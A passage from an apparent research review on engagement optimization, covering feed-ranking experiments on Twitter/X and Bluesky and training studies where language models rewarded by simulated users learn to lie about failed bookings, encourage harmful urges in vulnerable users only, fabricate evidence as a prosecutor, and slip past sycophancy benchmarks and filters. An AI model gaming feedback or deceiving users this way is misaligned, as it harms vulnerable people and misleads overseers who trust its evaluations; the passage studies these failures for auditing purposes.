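In an earlier version of the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, 62% of the political tweets that the algorithm chose expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feeds. The hostility score in the table counts non-political tweets as zero, so a feed could score higher just by containing more politics. That can't be the whole explanation, because hostility was also more common among the political tweets themselves. The percentages also show why the baseline matters.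 More than half of the political tweets in the chronological feeds were already angry, and an auditor who looked only at the ranked feeds would have attributed all of the anger to the algorithm.

Readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness after reading the ranked tweets. This surprised the researchers, who had predicted that the tweets would leave readers happier and less angry. They had reasoned that platforms use A/B tests to find the algorithms that bring users back, and that people come back to what makes them feel good. The algorithm seems to have picked tweets that provoked feelings of any kind, and anger much more than the others.

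Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. But participants in the audit said they wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and they preferred the chronological selection for political tweets. This is evidence of the problem in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where a platform mistakes what people do for what they want.

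Milli and colleagues then tried a third ranking. They scored the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged, giving 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The resulting feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Users' own answers had in effect produced an echo chamber, a feed in which they mostly hear from people who agree with them.

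Twitter's engagement ranking showed people more opposing views than a chronological feed did, but also angrier tweets. The other side wrote 16% of the political tweets in the engagement feeds and 11% in the chronological feeds. Reducing hostility may not require showing people fewer opposing views. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the feed tilting towards the reader's own side. They also had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, while a platform could search for civil posts from opponents.

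The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline. Over the years, Twitter's algorithm had influenced whom people followed and encouraged authors to write the kind of tweet it promoted, so the chronological feed already reflected some of its influence. That would make the measured effects too small. A chronological feed also isn't neutral, because it favours accounts that post constantly. Twitter's ranked feed could also include accounts the user didn't follow, so the comparison combines the effect of reordering tweets from followed accounts with the effect of adding tweets from other accounts.

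### Replies and the August 2026 reports on X

The findings in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), published in PNAS on 17 August, concern values more than rage. They are narrower than the headlines about the paper that month. Several outlets, including 404 Media in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), reported that X feeds people what they hate.

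Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and asked them how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed. They looked only at posts from accounts the user followed, so that strangers' posts in that feed would not skew the estimates.

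They then used correlation to measure agreement with each user's own ranking of values, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Posts from followed accounts agreed moderately with users' values (0.30). The values the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with them (−0.15), which was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. Users thought the algorithm matched their values better than it did, which suggests an auditor can't find this kind of mismatch just by asking people what they think of their feed.

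The likely explanation is how X weighs different kinds of engagement. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that slightly conflicted with theirs, presumably because they were arguing. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If replies got that maximum weight and every other action counted the same as a like, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total weight. An algorithm that treats angry replies as a sign of interest will then show users more posts that make them angry.

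This account is plausible but untested. The study is observational, and Epstein and colleagues say that an experiment still has to test the feedback loop. The data on users' own behaviour are also limited to 961 actions from 149 people, and the finding about replies rests on only a few dozen of them. Stanford HAI's coverage of the paper, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), stated that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the paper found the reverse for likes and reposts.

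Better support for the mechanism came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded that the heavy weighting of replies was "no longer true". According to 404 Media, he called the reply predictor the largest contributor to ragebait and said the company had known that angry replies led people to see more of it. X had recently given replies to friends' posts a fifteenfold boost, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He published no data, but an insider's account of how one signal was weighted and what happened when the company changed it is more informative than a correlation alone. The change also means that the algorithm Epstein and colleagues studied no longer exists in that form.

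### Experiments that changed people's feeds

An audit like Milli and colleagues' can show what a ranking selects, but its participants saw the tweets in a survey rather than using either feed over time. Other researchers have therefore replaced people's feeds for longer periods.

Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady led the study, which Nature published in May 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans used one of three feeds, assigned at random. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and one showed the newest posts first. The third, called "diversified extremity", ranked toxic posts and posts from very frequent posters lower, and constructive posts higher. The experiment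 was a clean test of an engagement objective because the researchers built the engagement algorithm themselves and knew its objective, which outsiders studying X or Facebook have to infer.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. The same algorithm had about twice the effect when the supply of posts and the mood of users changed, so a single audit at a quiet time could badly underestimate it. People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts.

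But they didn't post, like or share in a detectably different way. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. There, engagement ranking did make participants think such posts were more normal, and this was associated with stronger intentions to write them. It is easier to say in a study that you would post something than to post it under your own name, so the Bluesky result is the better guide to behaviour, at least over two months. After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed.

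Two further experiments tested the effect of taking divisive posts out of a platform's existing ranking. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 people on X, moving down posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy. Research in this area usually measures polarization with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate from 0 to 100 how warmly they feel towards each party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change after ten days corresponded to a 2.1-point fall in polarization. Milli and colleagues report that users liked and shared posts as much as before.

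In their own, far larger experiment, Stray and colleagues assigned 9,386 people either to the normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives, which ran for up to six months from September 2024. Two of the alternatives reordered existing posts. "Uprank Bridging" moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and a variant also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that defied party stereotypes and the other with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth, "Add News", inserted stories from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

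Averaged over all five algorithms, polarization fell by 0.027 SD, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 points. In the United States that gap has been widening by only about 0.6 points a year, so the narrowing reverses about two and a half years of change. Only two of the algorithms had a statistically significant effect on their own, Add News (0.044 SD) and the variant that also moved outrage down (0.042 SD). Polarization was one of ten main outcomes, seven of which, including news knowledge and support for political violence, showed no effect. One positive result in ten at the 5% level would not be very convincing, though it helps that all five algorithms moved polarization in the same direction.

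Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, as one would expect if the platforms had already tuned their feeds to hold attention. On X, it rose by 0.32 minutes, so X's ranking wasn't maximizing the time people spent there, and the company could have made feeds less divisive without losing engagement. However, users reported slightly worse experiences on average, mostly because of Add News and the stereotype-defying posts, perhaps because news is often bad and few people enjoy having their assumptions contradicted.

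### Why the 2020 experiments found no effect

These results seem to conflict with a large set of experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. Stray and colleagues list four changes tested on Facebook or Instagram: reducing reshared posts, showing people less from sources that shared their politics, removing political adverts, and replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one. None detectably changed polarization or other political attitudes.

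| Study | What people saw | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Tweets from both feeds, mixed in a survey | Reactions to each tweet, straight after reading it | Ranked tweets angrier, readers cooler towards the other side |
| Northwestern University | One of three whole feeds on Bluesky for eight weeks | Content, behaviour and weekly surveys | More outrage, more perceived hostility, same behaviour |
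| Piccardi and colleagues | X with hostile posts moved down for ten days | General feelings about the parties | Polarization fell by 2.1 points |
| Stray and colleagues | Five altered rankings on three platforms for up to six months | General feelings, behaviour and knowledge | Polarization fell by 1.5 points, no change in most outcomes |
| Meta's 2020 experiments | Four changes to Facebook or Instagram | General political attitudes | No detectable change |

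Differences in what the studies measured explain part of the conflict. Milli and colleagues asked people how a tweet had just made them feel about their opponents. The 2020 chronological experiment asked how people felt about the parties in general, between two weeks and three months after the change. A tweet can annoy someone without changing their opinion of a party months later, and Milli and colleagues say that the changes they saw may not last.

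The treatments differed too. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, while a switch to chronological order changes nearly everything about a feed, and some of those changes may cancel out. A real effect the size of Stray and colleagues' would also be easy to miss, so "no detectable change" and "a change of 0.027 SD" can both accurately describe the same small influence.

Switching an algorithm off may not reverse the effects of switching it on. In an experiment on X that Gizmodo's *Researchers Find That X's Algorithm Can Push Users to Lean More Conservative* describes, moving people from the chronological to the algorithmic feed changed some of their political opinions, but moving others in the opposite direction had no comparable effect. One reason, according to Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology, is that the algorithm had encouraged users to follow more right-leaning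 accounts, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If Facebook's algorithm had influenced people in a similar way before 2020, turning it off for three months would not have undone that. But polarization on X didn't change whichever way users were switched, so lasting effects like these can't explain every null result.

All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a small minority of users, so none could measure what would happen if a platform reranked everyone's feed and politicians and journalists changed what they wrote in response. Stray and colleagues expect the benefits would then be larger, but nobody has tested this.

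Together, the studies give good evidence that ranking by engagement favors posts that express anger and outrage, at least on Twitter and Bluesky. The evidence that this makes people more hostile in the long term is weak, and the effects researchers found were small.

### What carries over to generative models

The most useful thing to borrow from research on feeds is a baseline like the chronological feed. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is a model trained without the engagement objective, like Han and colleagues' version with no weight on predicted hearts. A company could also keep some of its users on such a model permanently. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* describes a similar experiment at Twitter, in which nearly two million users went without the platform's recommendations for years.

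Auditors could also ask users which answers they want, much as Milli and colleagues asked about individual tweets. A researcher could show a user both models' replies to a question she had really asked, in random order, and ask which kind she would like to get in future. If users choose one model's answers but spend more time with the other's, the company should explain why their stated and revealed preferences conflict. But the echo chamber in the Twitter audit suggests that auditors shouldn't treat stated preferences as a substitute for accuracy.

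The Bluesky study shows why content and effect need separate measurements. Outrage in the feed rose by up to 80% while behaviour stayed the same. Researchers who counted only likes and shares would have missed the large change in content, and if they had scored only the posts, they might have assumed a large change in people. For a chatbot, this means scoring the answers and separately testing what users believe or do after reading them.

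Replies on X show that a rare user action with a heavy weight can affect a ranking more than a common one, and that the same action can express opposite feelings. The chatbot equivalent of an angry reply is a message like "No, that's wrong, read my question again", which a measure of continued conversation would count as engagement. An auditor with access to training records should therefore check each signal's weight and read a sample of the conversations behind it.

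### Where the comparison breaks down

Twitter could only fill its feeds with tweets that people had posted, however strongly it weighted engagement. Feeds influence what people write, but only over time, as authors notice what succeeds. Training a generative model on user signals directly changes what the model writes, so the percentages from Twitter and Bluesky can't be used to estimate how far a chatbot's answers would shift.

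Engagement may also favor different content in chatbots than in feeds. People share posts in front of an audience, and Rathje and colleagues suggest that attacking the other side is a way for people to show that they belong to their own. Most chatbot conversations have no audience, which removes that motive, and the replies have to please only one person. It is reasonable to expect less outrage and more flattery from engagement-trained chatbots than from feeds, but feed experiments can't test this because the posts in a feed aren't written about the person reading them.

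Feeds are also more personalized than most models. If a Democrat argues with Republican posts on X, the proposed feedback loop puts more of them in her own feed. A company that trains a chatbot on user signals usually updates one model for everyone, so the preferences of people who click often also affect the answers given to people who never click. Comparing individual users may therefore reveal nothing about whether engagement shaped the model's answers.

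The main feed experiments measured anger, hostility and polarization, but not whether the posts were true, so they don't directly show how ranking by engagement affects accuracy. Gizmodo reports that traditional news appeared about 58% less often in X's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while posts by political activists appeared 27% more often. This is only indirect evidence about accuracy, because it concerns who wrote the posts. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, adding credible news to people's feeds didn't measurably improve their knowledge of the news.

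The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which an "intelligence algorithm" led participants to more accurate factual judgements than either engagement ranking or random order. This result doesn't establish whether engagement ranking did worse than random order, which we would need to know to conclude that ranking for engagement itself misleads people.

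Lastly, generative models have no equivalent of the chronological feed, a baseline that any researcher can define in a sentence and compute without the platform's input. Nobody can say how a chatbot would answer without its additional training, since a base model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Auditors can use a substitute, such as an earlier release or a competitor's model, but each will give a different figure for how much flattery the company added. An earlier release is the easiest to get, but if the company had already trained it on thumbs-up ratings, the comparison will show only what has changed since.

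## Training experiments with simulated users

A researcher who trains a model herself can compare it with the original, a baseline that auditors of commercial chatbots lack. She copies an existing model, trains the copy on a reward she has chosen, and gives both versions the same prompts. By training a second copy in the same way on a different reward, she can separate the effect of the reward from the effect of further training in general. Han and colleagues could use data from Meta's users for their experiment with hearts. Researchers outside the companies have no such users, so they usually simulate them with another language model.

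Training experiments with simulated users are the cleanest evidence available that rewarding a model for pleasing people can make it flatter or mislead them. Their weakness is that the researchers decide what the simulated users like.

### Simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) began this line of work with *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model talked to a batch of simulated users, and a second language model rated the conversations as those users would. The researchers treated the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, and used the updated model in the next round. They stopped when the ratings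 levelled off.

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What earned good ratings | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A harmful urge, such as drinking or violence | Support for the urge | Encouraged it, sometimes with advice on acting on it |
| Booking help | A request for a ticket, which fails out of the user's sight | No mention of the error | Claimed success, carried on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
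| Action advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | Left out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | A question that gives away the user's views | Agreement | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful answers appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had seldom given any. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, up to a version with 27 billion parameters.

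The booking result is the easiest to believe, because no user can see that the booking failed, and someone who thinks she has a ticket will be content until she reaches the airport. The action-advice result is the hardest to believe, because the researchers arranged for users who took the harmful action to enjoy it and then rate the chatbot well. Williams and colleagues themselves call that set-up unrealistic.

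### Why 2% of users can be enough

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. That is implausible in the therapy setting, where many people would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues split the users into two groups. The vulnerable users had backgrounds implying they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The others made their own decisions and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model encouraged their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same in a version of the experiment where the backgrounds no longer described anyone as gullible.

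Ratings from the other 98% don't necessarily override theirs, because the prompt includes the user's background and the model can earn high ratings from both groups by treating them differently.

The way the researchers picked training examples probably helped too. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) describes the original method as keeping the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations. If 2% of users are vulnerable, about three of the 160 conversations involve them. If those three get the top ratings, they make up nearly a third of the positive examples.

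Audits that rely on averages can miss this behavior. A chatbot that behaves well with 98% of users will look fine in most random samples, so finding the failures requires either a very large sample or prompts written to resemble the people at risk.

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal that engagement shaped its answer. Williams and colleagues took a model trained with simulated users, 10% of them vulnerable, and had it write out its reasoning before answering. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and its reasoning almost never led it to better advice.

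### Tests and filters that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The scores often didn't change, even for models trained on users who all rewarded bad answers. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. The therapy model stayed harmful even when ordinary safety examples made up as much as 75% of its training data, but its benchmark scores improved, which made the harm harder to detect.

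They also tried using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. The model then learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which a filter for lies would not catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples, and the model learned from the borderline ones that got through.

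GPT-4o-mini could detect the overt cases when given conversations drawn from the training prompts. Outside auditors don't have those prompts, so they should ask the company for a sample.

Eshuijs and colleagues reran three of the settings, all except booking, on 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They made half the users vulnerable and measured how much more encouragement or agreement the models gave those users than the rest. They also used a different training method, which compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones, so a model can learn only from answers it already tends to write.

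Selective harm appeared again, but its relation to model size depended on the setting. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in therapy conversations (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more in action advice and political questions (+0.81 and +0.72). To find out why, the researchers changed the action-advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between size and harm. When they also described the users' vulnerability openly and removed the differences in writing style, larger models became safer than smaller ones. Apparently, larger models respond better to an explicit warning but are also better at detecting when a user is seeking approval.

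Eshuijs and colleagues checked seven safety benchmarks and found that only one, a sycophancy test, strongly predicted which models would become harmful, and only in action advice. The models' behaviour before training predicted harm no better. Three Qwen models showed no difference between the two groups of users before training, but one of them ended up worse than much smaller models. Clean results for the starting model therefore don't show that engagement training was safe.

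Training on user ratings in one setting may also make a model more deceptive in others. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on therapy conversations rated by simulated users, then gave it a general test of deception. The original model was deceptive in 26.9% of cases. After fine-tuning on the best-rated conversations, the rate was 27.9% when no users were biased, 30.5% when 10% were, and 36.5% when all were.

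The result at 10%, which Hu and colleagues stress, is the weakest part of their evidence. The rate was lower at 20% (28.8%) than at 10%, so a difference of two or three points may well be noise. The rise across the whole range is more convincing. Their version with no biased users is a useful control because it separates the effect of biased ratings from the effect of training on therapy conversations.

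### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied public messages rather than private conversations. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

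For each source, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what each simulated person thought of the two messages. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new sources per task and used GPT-4o to judge whether each message was harmful. The table gives the results for text feedback.

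| Measure | Qwen before and after | Llama before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate against the untrained model | 50% → 50.5% | 50% → 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: win rate | 50% → 53.0% | 50% → 54.9% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media: win rate | 50% → 57.5% | 50% → 52.4% |
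| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The best-known figures from this paper are a 7.5% engagement boost and a 188.6% rise in disinformation. The boost means the simulated audience preferred the trained Qwen's post in 57.5% of contests, 7.5 points above an even split. Nobody measured clicks or time spent. Disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to about 49 in 1,024. Llama's disinformation rate fell over the same training but still ended higher than Qwen's.

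The headline figures for the other two tasks pair results from different models. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained on the majority's choices, while the 14% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, and the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. Figures from the same model still point in the same direction, but they don't support a precise estimate of how much deception increases with success.

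"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked whether a message contained a number or quantitative claim that was missing from the source. For example, one article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model wrote that 80 people had died, which counts as disinformation. A correct figure from outside the source would also count, but an invented quotation with no quantitative claim would not.

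Some of the changes are too small or too inconsistent to attribute to competition. When Qwen trained on the majority's choices in the sales task, misrepresentation rose by 57%, or about five more misleading pitches in 1,024, while its win rate barely moved. El and Zou didn't train a control on randomly chosen messages, so part of any change could come from fine-tuning itself. Their error margins come from running the judge three times, so they don't account for random variation in training.

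The most useful criticism of El and Zou's result comes from their own robustness check, in which they repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more often, but the harms changed. Election disinformation didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 77% with text feedback and fell by 12% with the other method. Only populist language and misrepresentation in sales rose for both models, both training methods and both audiences.

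*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that an audience reward can produce fabrication. The experiment used records of trials at London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence, which made claims outside the list easier to identify. A Qwen model played the prosecutor over three rounds of argument. After each round, a larger model playing a juror stated how likely it was to convict. The reward was almost entirely the change in that probability. It measured persuasion rather than engagement, but it had the same flaw of rewarding an effect on the audience without checking the facts.

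Training raised the average shift in the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model when the juror started at a 10% chance of conviction. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. One, in an 1804 murder case centred on rumours of a ghost, was the unsupported claim that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The trained models also invented more when they played a house seller and a nutritionist, roles they had not trained in.

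The researchers then asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true. Later versions were worse at recognising the same fabrications, even though the ones they produced were more obvious. So some of the increase is confusion rather than deceit, and an auditor who looks only for signs of intent to deceive would miss that part.

Across 8,800 transcripts, misrepresentation, false information and pressure to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with persuading the juror, after adjusting for the case and the set-up. Logical argument was also associated with persuasion. The reward didn't distinguish between these tactics, so training could reinforce whichever ones the model found most easily. The best remedy Wei and colleagues tried combined instructions on acceptable tactics, a few clean examples and a penalty for bad tactics.

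### Training a model to be warm

A reward from users might also reduce accuracy by changing a model's tone, which became more positive under Han and colleagues' heart reward. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect of a friendlier tone alone, with no audience or reward, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer without changing the content, then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewrites.

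The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is above all of these averages. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who feels low and thinks the Earth is flat gets sympathy and agreement from the warm model and a correction from the original.

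As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' errors rose by up to 3 points or fell by up to 13, depending on the model and condition. Fine-tuning in general is therefore unlikely to explain the warm models' extra errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only to 7 points.

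Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model did worse on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. An auditor who relied on these tests would have passed the warm models.

The two findings make it plausible that rewarding hearts makes a chatbot warmer and therefore less accurate, but no experiment here has tested both steps together. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the tone directly, and a company that rewards accuracy as well as users' approval might get a friendly model that still corrects people.

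### How far simulated audiences resemble people

The two example biographies that El and Zou print describe fictional characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Characters like these may be enough to make the simulated audience's choices vary, but they are a poor sample of shoppers or voters.

El and Zou compared one result with human choices. They showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained version's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The significance test assumes the choices are independent, but each person judged about 25 pairs, so the result is less certain than it looks. The comparison covered one model and one task, and it didn't test whether the descriptions misled people. Nobody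 checked the election or social media results with people.

A more basic problem is that simulated users may not reproduce how sycophancy develops in longer conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared human and simulated users talking to chatbots. The chatbot was more sycophantic than the human users, and each side's sycophancy increased the other's. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbot from their first reply to it, and as their sycophancy increased, the chatbot's decreased. Training on simulated conversations could therefore miss the slow mutual escalation that happens with people. Williams and colleagues' conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, which limits this problem but is too short to show the escalation. When they tried longer conversations, the training became unstable.

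Experiments with simulated users could overstate or understate the problem. Real users know things that a simulated audience doesn't, and El and Zou point out that they may punish invented facts. But real users can also be lonely or ill, and they come back for months. Williams and colleagues argue that their result doesn't depend on most users being like the simulated ones, since 2% was enough. Researchers still have to show that such a minority exists and gives thumbs-up ratings. Outsiders can't study this directly, but companies can, as Nie and colleagues did when they kept retraining Meta's characters on live traffic.

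The judges are also language models, and the amount of human checking varies. El and Zou had humans label 20 messages for each kind of harm. The judge did well on four kinds but missed four of the ten messages that the humans considered unsafe encouragement. Eshuijs and colleagues rated 150 answers and found that the judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, though it rated the advice as less harmful than they did. The model that assigned the rewards was less reliable, and its estimates of user satisfaction agreed poorly with a second model's. Wei and colleagues used the same model as juror and as judge of the prosecutor's tactics, so any blind spot would affect both roles.

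Most of the models were small by 2026 standards, and GPT-4o, the largest one trained, came out in 2024. Larger models were safer in one of Eshuijs and colleagues' settings and more harmful in two, so there is no sound way to extrapolate from these results to a current commercial chatbot.

### Changes an auditor could look for

An auditor can start by looking for details that the source doesn't support. After training, these increased in every setting that Wei and colleagues tested and in most of El and Zou's sales and election runs, though not in Llama's social media posts. The auditor can give a chatbot an article or a product description, ask for a lively post about it, and count the figures and features it added. She should make the same request of an earlier version or a comparable model, because Llama invented numbers in nearly 8% of its posts even before training.

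Models also agreed with mistaken users in both Williams and colleagues' political setting and Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models. Evaluators can measure this by asking the same question with and without a wrong belief attached, and the test is more sensitive when the user also says they feel sad. Plain factual questions would have understated the problem in the warm models.

Missing warnings are easy to overlook because each sentence in the answer may be true. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the model stopped mentioning the downsides of harmful choices. Eshuijs and colleagues found that phrases of caution and flat refusals lowered their simulated users' ratings in all three settings. In the two advice settings, advice to see a professional also lowered ratings, while asking the user a question raised them. An auditor could count these features across versions of a chatbot, with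 experts deciding which user questions call for a warning.

The 2% result is a reason to test models with pairs of prompts that ask for the same advice but seem to come from different users, such as one who sounds independent and one who sounds eager for approval. It is better to show this difference through writing style than to state it, because larger models became more careful when the prompt described the vulnerability outright.

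None of these changes is specific to engagement training. Ibrahim and colleagues produced a weaker and less consistent version of the warm models' errors just by instructing ordinary models to be warm. An auditor who finds the pattern in a commercial chatbot should therefore ask to see the operator's hidden instructions as well as the training rewards.

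## What people reward when they rate or return to a chatbot

In the experiments with simulated users, researchers decided which answers earned a good rating, but a chatbot trained on real users' ratings will learn to flatter only if those users reward flattery. They generally rate a chatbot somewhat higher when it takes their side, though how much higher depends on who is rating and what the chatbot is agreeing with. Most of the evidence concerns validation, meaning approval of what a user has done or believes, and much of it comes from questions about relationships, where an auditor has no correct answer to check against.

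### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). The first of their three datasets was 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these posts, forum users had judged that the poster was. The third was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

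The main measure was the endorsement rate, which is the share of replies that approved of the user's action, counting only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. The models cleared the poster of wrongdoing in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

The paper's best-known result, that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* followed the paper's wording and told readers that a chatbot is 49% more likely than a human to affirm their view. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title as the paper, gives the rates for the advice questions. Humans endorsed the user in 39.1% of cases and the models in 77.2% to 94.3%, with an average of 87.4%, a gap of 48 points. A relative increase of 49% would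 have put the models' average at 58%, lower than the rate of any model tested.

Stanford University (2026) explains that the figure of 49 combines the advice questions and the Reddit posts. The models' endorsement rate exceeded the human rate by 48 percentage points on the advice questions and 51 on the Reddit posts, which averages to 49 over all 5,027 prompts. A relative increase cannot be calculated for the Reddit posts because the researchers chose posts for which the human rate was zero. The Decoder correctly reported the advice results as 38 to 55 percentage points above the human baseline. The models endorsed people seeking advice about 2.2 times as often as humans did, so "49% more often" understates the result.

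The gap shrinks to about 13 points when the excluded replies are counted. On the advice questions, 57% to 86% of each model's replies and 69% of human replies took no explicit side. Explicit endorsements made up about 25% of all replies from the average model and 12% of those from humans. Models still endorsed users about twice as often on average, though Qwen and Mistral-7B were roughly level with humans.

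The comparison also depends on who the human advisers were. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, points out that they were columnists and mostly anonymous strangers, while many people would otherwise have asked a friend or a spouse, who might be just as quick to take their side. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, and the newest was GPT-5, so the rates can't replace a test of a current chatbot.

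### What approval did to the people who got it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit dilemmas where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had disagreed. Each participant read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the poster's actions. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone, and the second varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had told to either approve or disapprove of the participant's actions.

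The table shows how much approval changed people's answers compared with disapproval. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

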